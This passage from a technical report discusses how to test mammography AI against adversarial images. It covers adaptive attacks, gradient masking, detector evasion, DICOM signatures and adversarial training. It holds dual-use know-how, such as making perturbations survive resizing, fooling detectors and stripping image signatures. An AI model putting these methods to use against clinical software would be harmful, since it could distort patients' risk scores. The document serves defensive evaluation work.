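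Tests that don't account for file saving and image resizing can make the device look weaker or stronger than it is. Changes calculated directly on the network's input may disappear when saved to a file. A pattern calculated for the full-size image may average out when the software shrinks it, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model resisted it. An attacker who includes the shrinking step in the gradient calculation can choose a pattern that survives.

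The software may reject some altered images as invalid. The tester should count these separately, because the attacker has not obtained a false score but the patient has no score either. The checks that reject altered images may also reject unaltered mammograms, so the test report should state how often this happens and how accurate the device is on unaltered images.

Testing robustness requires more than one attack. Projected gradient descent is a sensible start when the change to each pixel is limited, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on the single-step gradient-sign method, which its inventors never intended as a strong test. They also recommend attacks that use only the model's outputs and attacks transferred from a substitute model. These should usually do worse than a white-box attack, so their main value in a white-box test is to reveal when the gradient attack has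 gone wrong.

Some attacks need no calculation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. A robustness test for mammography AI could easily include the same changes, along with small rotations and changes of contrast.

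### Why weak tests mislead

If a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to 8 bits, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The calculated gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails, but adversarial images still exist, as the linear example showed for rounding.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues studied a form they named obfuscated gradients, which results from the design of a defence. A step such as rounding can destroy the gradient, random changes to the image can make it unreliable, and a very long chain of calculations can make it vanish or become enormous.

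They also found ways around each problem. For rounding, the attacker runs the software normally to get the score but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. For a random step, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. They tested these adaptive attacks on nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was not among the seven, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

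The same paper lists results that should make a tester suspect the attack rather than trust the model.

| Test result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | A working gradient should find those changes more easily |
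| A larger budget does not increase success | The larger budget includes every change the smaller one allowed |
| An unlimited budget does not reach 100% success | The attacker could replace the whole image |

Running an attack for too few steps can make an undefended model look more robust than it is. Testers can check for this by doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original attack used too few steps.

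#### From standard attacks to adaptive ones

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program designed so that testers don't have to choose the basic settings themselves. It combines two improved versions of projected gradient descent with an attack called FAB and a black-box attack called Square Attack. The gradient-descent versions start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and restart from the best image found so far.

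AutoAttack, when run on more than 50 models from 35 papers, measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%. In one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient had vanished because the network's internal scores were so large. Dividing those scores by a constant did not change the model's predictions, but it made ordinary projected gradient descent far more effective.

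Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It needs changes to work on a mammography model that chooses between cancer and no cancer, because one of its loss formulas uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores and the model has only two classes. For a risk score, the tester can attack the log-odds, z, directly, raising it in one run and lowering it in another.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows why testing with a standard program is only a minimum. It covers 13 defences from major conferences. Almost all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence, often with a simpler attack than the developers had used.

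One of these defences, ME-Net, randomly removed pixels and reconstructed the image before classifying it. The developers' own attack ignored much of this randomness and left the model with 35% accuracy. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random versions at each step lowered accuracy to 15%. For a model that combined ME-Net with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below what adversarial training achieved alone. ME-Net had apparently weakened the attacks used in training, so the model learned less from them.

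Another defence looked strong partly because the code used to attack it left out the sign function from projected gradient descent. At one budget, this attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time, while a version with a different loss succeeded more than 32% of the time. The gap was much larger than usual, which led Tramèr and colleagues to inspect the code.

Such problems continued after 2020. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations and found that very few consistently outperformed the rest. The benchmark scores an attack by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks combined (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025). On CIFAR-10, the main gradient attack from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another because the implementations differed in details such as the number of restarts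 and the choice of loss.

A manufacturer needs to report more than the name of the attack. A reviewer would also want the software version, the loss function, the number of steps and restarts, and evidence that the same code can defeat a model already known to be weak. After running the standard attacks, the tester should study each defence and design an attack for it. Current practice combines both kinds of attack, and a good AutoAttack result alone is not enough to show robustness.

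### What went wrong in chest X-ray studies

Studies of medical imaging AI have often tested robustness inadequately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021. Each paper used only one chest X-ray data set, and nine tested only one network design. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model, and only two included a strong defence. Most used potentially strong attacks, but with few steps and small budgets.

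Ghamizi and colleagues tested models that recognise up to 18 diseases, using 5,120 images from each test set. They measured how often the model's top-ranked disease was still correct after 25 steps of projected gradient descent, an attack limited here to changing each pixel by at most one 8-bit grey level. The result depended heavily on the choice of data. Under attack, a model trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health was 13.8% accurate on images from the same collection, 34.4% on a second collection and 3.3% on a third. A manufacturer that tested at only one hospital could easily get an unrepresentative result.

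Their own results show some of the warning signs. When they increased the budget from half a grey level to four, robust accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%, although a larger budget can't make a model more robust. They suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. For a model trained on several collections together, attacks transferred from other models lowered accuracy to about 2.4%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 4.8%.

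A further experiment supports the suspicion that the original attack was weak. Steering the first model towards diseases that rarely occur with the original one lowered its robust accuracy from 13.8% to 2.7%. The original attack raised the total error across all diseases, but the measure counted only the top-ranked one, so some of the error it caused probably did not affect the score. Ghamizi and colleagues dispute earlier reports of attacks that always succeed, but their results are only partly convincing on that point. The results are more useful as evidence that an attack should target the outcome the tester plans to measure.

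The mammography experiments have similar gaps. Yilmaz used a single-step attack, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues stopped after 20 steps. Weak attacks matter most when researchers report that a defence works. If they trained and tested with the same attack, adversarial training may help less than it appears to.

### Measuring the damage

For a device that gives a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of cases it still gets right when the tester attacks each one. The attack success rate is defined less consistently. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 20 of those 80. Its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 40% under the formula that Cinà and colleagues give, which counts every wrong answer after the attack, including on images the model already got wrong. Researchers who count only images the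 model first got right would report 20 out of 80, or 25%.

Testers should combine results from several attacks image by image. Suppose a model classifies all 100 test images correctly, and each of two attacks makes it misclassify a different 20. Accuracy is 80% under either attack alone, but robust accuracy is 60%, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image. Plotting robust accuracy against the maximum allowed change is more informative than reporting it at one point, because a model may hold up well against changes of 4 grey levels and fail completely at 8.

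The AUC under attack measures how much an attacker can disrupt the ranking of patients, but it can miss a serious failure in a risk score. If an attack adds the same amount to every woman's log-odds, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, even though thousands of women may cross a threshold.

A test of a risk-scoring device should therefore report the score itself in three ways:

- The largest shift, in percentage points and log-odds. The median and 95th percentile should accompany it, since the largest value depends heavily on how many women the tester includes.
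- The share of women whose score crosses a guideline threshold, with upward and downward moves counted separately. The same figure for ordinary repeat exams gives a baseline.
- Calibration under attack, which compares the altered predictions with the cancer rates that analysts actually observed.

The fourth group in Allix5's clinical study can be used to illustrate how an attack could change calibration. The group's average prediction was 1.68%, and its observed rate was 1.85%. Moving a score from 1.2% to 1.9% requires raising its log-odds by 0.47. If an attack applied the same shift to this group, the average prediction would rise to about 2.7%. The women's actual risk would still be 1.85%, so the device would overstate it by nearly half. This is a hypothetical calculation, and it does not measure how Allix5 responds to an attack.

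#### What 300 failed attacks would show

Suppose a tester attacks one exam from each of 300 randomly chosen women who score below 1.7%, and never moves a score above that threshold. Let q be the share of all such women on whom the attack would succeed. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If an attack fails on all 300 women in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true success rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 failures less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same limit. If the attack instead succeeded on 15 of the 300 women, the estimated success rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

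The 1% limit applies only to that attack, at that budget, on that version of the software and for women like those in the sample. A better attack could succeed on the exams of half of the same 300 women without contradicting this limit. The calculation also requires 300 different women, because several exams from one woman are likely to give similar results.

Small subgroups leave much more uncertainty. If only 30 of the 300 women were Asian and no attack succeeded on their images, the upper limit on the success rate for that group would be 9.5%. Lowering the limit to about 1% for each group would take about 300 women per group. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits relevant demographic groups similarly. Robustness results should be broken down the same way, especially for Allix5,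 whose calibration varied between groups even without an attack. Breast density and the model of X-ray machine would also be sensible categories.

### Other tests that can look similar

Manufacturers also run fuzz tests and penetration tests, both of which the FDA recommends for cybersecurity. These don't replace testing the model itself with adversarial attacks. A fuzz test sends the software large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs, such as a DICOM file whose header gives the wrong image size. In a penetration test, people with permission try to break into the system as an intruder would.

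| Test | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial test | Small changes that produce a false score | Malformed files, stolen passwords and changes outside the budget |
| Fuzz test | Crashes and errors in file handling | A valid mammogram that gets a false score without an error |
| Penetration test | Ways to reach or change images and results | A weak model, if the testers have no reason to attack it |
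| Reproducibility across scanners | Score differences between machines or repeat exams | Rare combinations of pixels that an attacker would search for |

Mirsky and colleagues intercepted CT scans in a working hospital as a penetration test. The test showed that someone could reach the images, but not whether the hospital's AI was robust, because the connection would have been unencrypted either way. A penetration tester who can already rewrite the result message may reasonably stop without testing the AI.

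Random testing is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. The 1,020 random variations in Clairity's repeat-exam test likewise had little chance of revealing a rare failure.

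An adversarial test can't replace testing on images from a new scanner. A new scanner may change the brightness and sharpness of the whole image by more than the attack budget allows, and this could affect every patient at a clinic without anyone intending harm.

### What technical standards offer

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove how a network behaves over a range of inputs. The series gives manufacturers a vocabulary and a choice of methods, but it isn't specific to mammography and doesn't provide a clinically justified limit on the size of the perturbations to test.

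The 2025 NIST report deals more directly with attackers. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. It classes adversarial examples as "evasion" attacks. It also places grey-box attacks between white-box and black-box attacks. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the network's design but not its weights. This category would suit many of the hospital cases, where an insider knows something about the product but does not have a copy of it.

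Vassilev and colleagues say that developers need to test defences against strong adaptive attacks because earlier defences have failed. They also report that some black-box attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries, which a clinic with unrestricted use of the software might be able to send. The report's guidance is voluntary and deliberately doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. A manufacturer can use its terminology to describe a test clearly, but must still justify its own pass mark, such as the largest share of women an attack may move across the 1.7% threshold.

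## Detecting altered images

A hospital can check for altered mammograms in two ways. It can run a detector, a program that examines the image for signs of an attack, or it can use cryptography to check that the file has not changed since the X-ray unit produced it. A detector works independently of the X-ray unit, but it misses some attacks and raises false alarms. A cryptographic check is far more reliable, but only if someone has set it up before the image leaves the unit.

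### What a detector measures

Many detectors examine an image's features, the numbers that each layer of the network produces from it. A tiny change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers, so an attacked mammogram may have features unlike those of any unaltered one.

Kernel density measures how crowded an image's neighbourhood is:

KD(x) = the average of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²) over training images x′ of the predicted class

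Here z stands for the features, and σ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The density is high for an image with many close neighbours and near zero for an isolated one.

The Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), measures how far an image's features, z, lie from their average, μ, relative to their normal variation, Σ. A small deviation therefore counts heavily in a feature that normally varies little. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the features fill an m-dimensional region evenly, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵐ. A value of m that is unusual for clean images suggests that the image may have been altered.

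Other detectors run the model twice, once on the image as received and once after smoothing it, compressing it or adding noise, and flag the image if the two outputs differ greatly. This method relies on the processing disrupting the attacker's pattern more than the anatomy, which doesn't happen with every model. In the linear example, random noise would barely change the attacked image's score, so a detector that adds noise depends on real networks being nonlinear.

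A developer can also train a separate classifier to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. It may learn signs of alteration that nobody thought to measure, but only from the attacks in its training set.

### Results on medical images

Early detectors performed very well on medical images. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The stronger attacks reduced accuracy to below 1% while changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the intensity range. A kernel density detector separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC above 99% in every test. On everyday photographs, such detectors often had AUCs below 80% against some of the same attacks.

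Ma and colleagues give two reasons why altered medical images are easier to detect than altered photographs. Medical images produce fairly simple patterns inside the network, so a small distortion stands out. The attacks also change large areas outside the lesion and shift the network's attention to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. In an altered photograph of a cat, the attention only moved from the ear to the face.

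Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, give a more exact explanation. In a network with two possible answers, the gradient of the loss for feature i in the second-to-last layer is

(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the probability of the answer the attacker wants, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the fixed weights that connect the feature to the two answers. Since 1 − p₁ is always positive, the sign never changes. Every step of the attack pushes the feature the same way, until it is far outside the normal range. This is equally true of everyday images, but the features of medical images moved further in their tests.

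*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) is the main comparison that includes mammograms. It compared five detectors using 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 4,000 brain lesions on MRI and the 1,696 mammographic lesions from the group's earlier attack study. Two detectors were neural networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121, and the other three were simpler classifiers that used features extracted by a DenseNet. All five were trained on clean images and copies attacked with the basic iterative method, a close relative of projected gradient descent.

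The researchers tested the detectors on a mix of clean and attacked images, using three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the basic iterative method. The table shows the share of images each detector correctly classified as clean or attacked when the attack was projected gradient descent. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | CT, budget 0.004 | Mammography, budget 0.004 | Mammography, budget 0.008 | MRI, budget 0.004 |
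|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 78.9% | 86.9% |

ResNet50 also scored 100% on mammograms under the other two attacks. The random forest scored only 58.8% under the gradient-sign attack.

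Even the detector with the perfect score could raise many false alarms. The test set had about 565 clean lesions, and finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million exams.

The detectors did worse on very small changes. Joel and colleagues find this tolerable because such changes also affect the diagnosis less. That is less reassuring for a risk score, where a small shift in the score can move a woman across a guideline threshold.

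They also report that detection raised the mammography model's accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked images from 50.2% to 76.4%. But the second figure leaves out the attacked images that the detector caught, so it is just the model's usual accuracy on clean images. A patient whose image sets off the detector still has no result.

Stronger attacks can be harder to detect. *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* reports that the accuracy of three established detectors on everyday photographs fell by as much as 27% as the attacks grew stronger. One of the three compares the model's outputs before and after simplifying the image. If the attack is strong, the model may still give the wrong answer after the image is simplified.

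*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) describes a detector that adds random noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the model's output. It flags the image if that change is more than twice the standard deviation seen in clean images. In tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, it caught on average 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

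These averages leave out attacks that did not noticeably change the prediction. With those failed attacks included, the detection rate for attacks on one chest X-ray model was 86.1%. Missing a failed attack hardly matters if the diagnosis stays the same, but a continuous risk score has no clear line between failure and success. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, but they did not test it against any adaptive attack, such as the gradient averaging that Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences.

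### Attackers who expect a detector

All these results come from attacks aimed only at the diagnostic model. An attacker who expects a detector will try to fool both. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them with attacks that were designed with the detector in mind. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. One approach had to flag 40% of clean photographs to catch 70% of the attacked ones.

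Detectors can also be evaded on medical images. Yao and colleagues designed an attack that keeps an image's internal features close to those of clean images, and tested it on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and brain CT scans. Most of the detectors' AUCs fell from nearly 100% to below 80%. For the Mahalanobis detector, many fell below 20%, which means it usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. The same sensitivity that made ordinary attacks easy to detect also made them easier to disguise. The attacker knew the diagnostic model's weights but not which detector was in use.

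Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows why a reliable detector would be such an achievement. Suppose a system gives the right answer for a clean image, x, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within a distance ε. Anyone could then build a classifier that resists all changes up to ε/2:

1. Take an altered image that lies within ε/2 of x.
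2. If the system accepts it, use the system's answer.
3. If the system rejects it, search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the system accepts. The search can't come up empty, because x itself is in range.
4. Use the answer for the image found. It lies within ε of x, so an accepted answer must be correct.

The search would take far too long in practice to produce a usable classifier, so the proof is more useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. This check assumes that more computing time alone would not produce such classifiers, which was a judgement about the field in 2021 and not part of the proof.

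Recent work has improved the testing of detectors more than detection itself. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares the network's layers with one another and includes attacks on the detector itself in its tests, though on small everyday photographs. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) warns that detectors can look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker targets their score. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) finds no satisfactory general-purpose detector and calls for methods with mathematical guarantees. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about defences in general.

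An attacker without the model's weights may have to submit many nearly identical images and see how the output changes. Some detectors look for these sequences instead of examining only the finished image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes one such detector and reports that an attack designed to avoid it succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. This approach could suit mammography, where a clinic has little reason to submit dozens of almost identical copies of one exam. It would not stop someone who prepares the image on a substitute model and submits it once.

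Forged tumours need different detectors because a convincing forgery can have normal features. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) introduces a data set covering six types of medical imaging and twelve image generators, and a detector that looks for the faint traces generators leave. The detector outperformed human experts, which is important because the radiologists in Pittsburgh missed many forged mammograms. A hospital worried about both problems would need both kinds of detector and have to handle the false alarms from each.

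### Ten altered exams in a million

Suppose that someone has altered 10 of a million exams, and that a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Altered | Not altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 10,010 |
| No alarm | about 0 | about 989,990 | about 989,990 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, they would need more than 800 hours to find ten altered exams. The noise detector, with its 3.0% false alarm rate, would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

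For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 10 clean exams in a million, a specificity of 99.999%. Demonstrating that specificity would take about 300,000 clean exams without a false alarm. Most studies use a few hundred or a few thousand images, and some have not tested clean images at all. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) points out that the developers of one well-known detector evaluated it only on adversarial images, which can't reveal false alarms.

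The figure of 10 in a million is only an assumption, since nobody knows how often anyone alters medical images. The same detector is much more useful where tampering is more likely. If an insurer audits 1,000 exams from a suspect clinic and 10 are altered, it will get about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones.

Comparing clinics' alarm counts could also help, but only to a limited extent. An honest clinic with 1,000 exams would have about 10 false alarms, and the dishonest one about 20 alarms in all. Among 1,000 honest clinics of that size, about three would have 20 or more by chance.

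### Checking where the file came from

Cryptography avoids most of this uncertainty because it checks whether the file has changed, without analysing the picture. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one pixel by one grey level gives a completely different fingerprint. But a hash stored beside the image offers little protection, because an intruder who changes the image can also calculate a new hash.

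A digital signature uses a pair of keys to detect changes to an image file. The X-ray unit calculates a hash of the file and encrypts it with a private key that never leaves the unit. The AI software decrypts the hash with the matching public key, calculates the hash of the file it received, and compares the two. If they differ, the file has changed. An intruder can't produce a valid new signature without the private key, however much they know about the AI model.

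DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) sets the rules for signatures in medical image files. The signature is stored in the file's header, with a certificate that identifies the owner of the signing key. Manufacturers may choose among several hash functions, including MD5, although the standard notes that MD5's inventors advise against it. Researchers have produced different files with the same hash under both MD5 and SHA-1, so a new product should use the SHA-2 family.

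DICOM's creator signature shows that an image's pixels have not changed since the machine made the file. Its authorization signature shows that they are the same pixels a technician or physician saw when approving the image. The authorization signature would not reveal an adversarial change made before approval, because the person approving the image would see nothing wrong.

Encryption in transit protects an image only while it is being sent. DICOM connections can use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web pages, to prevent someone on the network from reading or changing the image. If an intruder has already altered the file in the PACS, TLS will still deliver the altered version to the AI software.

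A watermark hides information in an image's pixels. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) distinguishes robust watermarks, which survive changes such as compression and can identify the source, from fragile ones, which break when anyone modifies the image. Both are harder to remove than a signature in the header. However, watermarks slightly degrade the image, have no common standard, and usually require the sender and recipient to share a secret. A neural network might also learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease if only some of its training images have one.

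Developers often propose hiding the watermark in the background, such as the black area around the breast in a mammogram, so that it doesn't alter the diagnostic part of the image. A change confined to the breast would then leave the watermark intact and go undetected, unless the watermark included a fingerprint of the breast pixels.

| Protection | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
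| Hash kept in a separate, secure place | The file is the same as when someone calculated the hash | Earlier changes |
| Creator signature | The pixels are the same as when the machine signed them | Earlier changes, or a stolen key |
| Authorization signature | The pixels are the ones a person approved | Changes that the person could not see |
| Encrypted transfer | Nobody changed the file between two machines | Changes on either machine |
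| Watermark | The source of the image or, if fragile, that it is unchanged | Changes that the design does not cover |

### Where signatures fall short

A signature cannot reveal a change made before signing. If malicious software on the X-ray workstation alters the image first, the unit will sign the altered version and every later signature check will succeed. The change may also be physical. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, a 2026 study of microscope images, describes how someone could tamper with slide holders or coverslips before scanning. A small object stuck to the skin would have the same effect in mammography.

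An intruder can also delete the signature. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that this works wherever signed and unsigned images are both in use, because an unsigned file arouses no suspicion. Software defaults can make this easier. According to *dcmsign.1*, the manual page for DCMTK's open-source signing tool, the tool by default verifies any signature it finds and passes files that have none. An administrator has to choose a stricter option to reject unsigned files.

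Legitimate processing can also invalidate a signature, because lossy compression, cropping and resizing change the pixels. The AI software should therefore check the signature before it does anything else to the file. If the PACS has already compressed the image, the software needs the original or a new signature from a system it trusts. Certificates usually expire after a few years, but hospitals keep mammograms for much longer. A trusted timestamp can show that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid, though the timestamp's signature will eventually expire too.

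The main weakness of these protections is that few hospitals have used them. DICOM has included encrypted connections since 2000 and signatures since 2001, but Eichelberg and colleagues found in 2020 that very few imaging machines supported either and that hospitals did not commonly use them on their internal networks. Because most of their equipment couldn't use signatures, hospitals had little reason to ask for them, which gave manufacturers little reason to add them.

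Someone also has to issue, renew and revoke the certificates for every machine, and in 2020 there was no widely accepted standard for doing this in a PACS. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* described a similar obstacle in 2007. A small computer between the X-ray unit and the network can sign images for a machine that cannot sign its own, but any image altered before it reaches that computer will still get a valid signature.

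Signing is probably still far from routine, though there may have been progress since 2020. In 2026, after a study in which AI-generated X-rays deceived radiologists, the Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* listed invisible watermarks and automatic signatures at the moment of capture among the recommended solutions. This recommendation would hardly be necessary if most machines already had these features. For now, a product such as Allix5 can check a creator signature only if the mammography unit has written one.

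### After an alarm

A failed signature check and a detector alarm call for different responses. A failed check is strong evidence that the file has changed, though the cause may be compression or a software fault. The device should withhold its result and fetch the image again from the X-ray unit or another trusted copy. If that copy passes, the device can analyse it, and the hospital's security staff can compare the two files to see what changed and where.

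A detector alarm is much weaker evidence. If only one alarm in a thousand is a real attack, staff who have to treat each one as a security incident will soon learn to ignore them. The device could first compare the file automatically with a trusted copy. A match would rule out tampering on the way to the software, but not at the X-ray unit. Asking a radiologist to look at the image would add little, since an adversarial change may be invisible. Repeating the mammogram would expose the woman to more radiation, so it should be a last resort.

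Software that checks image signatures also needs a rule for unsigned images. Rejecting them all would make the software useless in many hospitals, while accepting them all would let an intruder bypass the check by removing the signature. One compromise is to keep a list of the X-ray units that sign their images and reject unsigned images only from those units.

The harm from withholding a result depends on the device. A five-year risk score can usually wait a day or two. If triage software withholds its result, the exam should go into the normal reading queue, so that a false alarm does not delay a cancer diagnosis. An attacker might also trigger alarms on purpose to disable the software, so the hospital needs a way to work without it.

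Allix5 has no screen of its own, so a warning about a suspect image would have to reach staff through the clinical systems that show its scores. The warning should state clearly that no score is available, because a blank field or a zero could be mistaken for a low risk. It should not include the detector's own score, which would help an attacker adjust the next attempt.

The hospital should keep the suspect file, the software version and a log of who handled the image. Eichelberg and colleagues recommend audit trails for this purpose, but warn that the server holding them is an attractive target. If the hospital confirms tampering, it needs to recheck other exams that took the same route, including those that were not flagged, and correct any scores that clinicians have already used.

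False alarms are worth counting separately for each clinic, machine and patient group. Detectors respond to unusual features, so they may flag women with implants or uncommon anatomy more often. Those women would then go without a score more often, even if nobody attacked the device.

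## Making models harder to fool

Besides adding detectors and signatures, which leave the model as fragile as before, developers can make the model itself less sensitive to small changes in an image. The usual method is adversarial training, which recovered much of the accuracy that Joel and colleagues' mammography model had lost under attack.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the original images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has made every image as hard as the budget allows:

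minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

Researchers call this a min-max problem. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. The attack has to run again at every training step, because an image that fooled the network may not fool it once the weights have changed.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, give the procedure in detail. With their settings, one training step on attacked images goes like this:

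1. Take 64 images with known diagnoses.
2. Attack each image with ten rounds of projected gradient descent, moving every pixel by 0.0025 per round within a budget of 0.005.
3. Run the altered images through the network and measure the loss against the correct diagnoses.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

Adversarial training with ten attack rounds per step needs eleven gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one, so it takes roughly eleven times as long. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used seven rounds and trained on only five mammograms at a time, presumably because larger batches of 1,024-pixel images would not fit in memory. Clairity's training set had about 366,000 exams, or nearly 1.5 million images if each exam had all four views, so a product like Allix5 would need considerable extra computation. The developer does this extra work during training, and the finished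 model runs as fast as before.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

A model that learns to ignore fragile patterns may lose some useful ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models for everyday photographs with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On clean photographs, the adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the data set and the attack budget. The CIFAR-10 model most robust to changes of up to eight 8-bit grey levels per pixel classifies 93.6% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. It classifies 75.3% of attacked photographs correctly, a large improvement on the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured under attack in 2018.

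Medical images show a similar trade-off. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment on five medical data sets. A network that could learn only from adversarial changes still recognised pneumonia on unaltered chest X-rays with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The fragile patterns in these images evidently carry information about the diagnosis.

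They then trained robust models with a method called TRADES, which adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

loss on the clean image + β × (difference between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image)

A larger β favours stability over accuracy. The second term doesn't use the correct answer, so it could suit a risk score, since a woman's true risk is never known exactly.

The robust models lost 2 to 12 percentage points on clean images. But they usually did better on images with ordinary faults such as blur, noise or altered contrast. The two largest losses show both effects:

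| Data set | Ordinary model, clean images | Robust model, clean images | Ordinary model, faulty images | Robust model, faulty images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

When AutoAttack changed pixels by up to four 8-bit grey levels, the ordinary models were almost always wrong, while the robust ones were still right 57% to 74% of the time. All the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Mouton and colleagues also didn't train the ordinary models on faulty images, though doing so might have closed part of the gap more easily.

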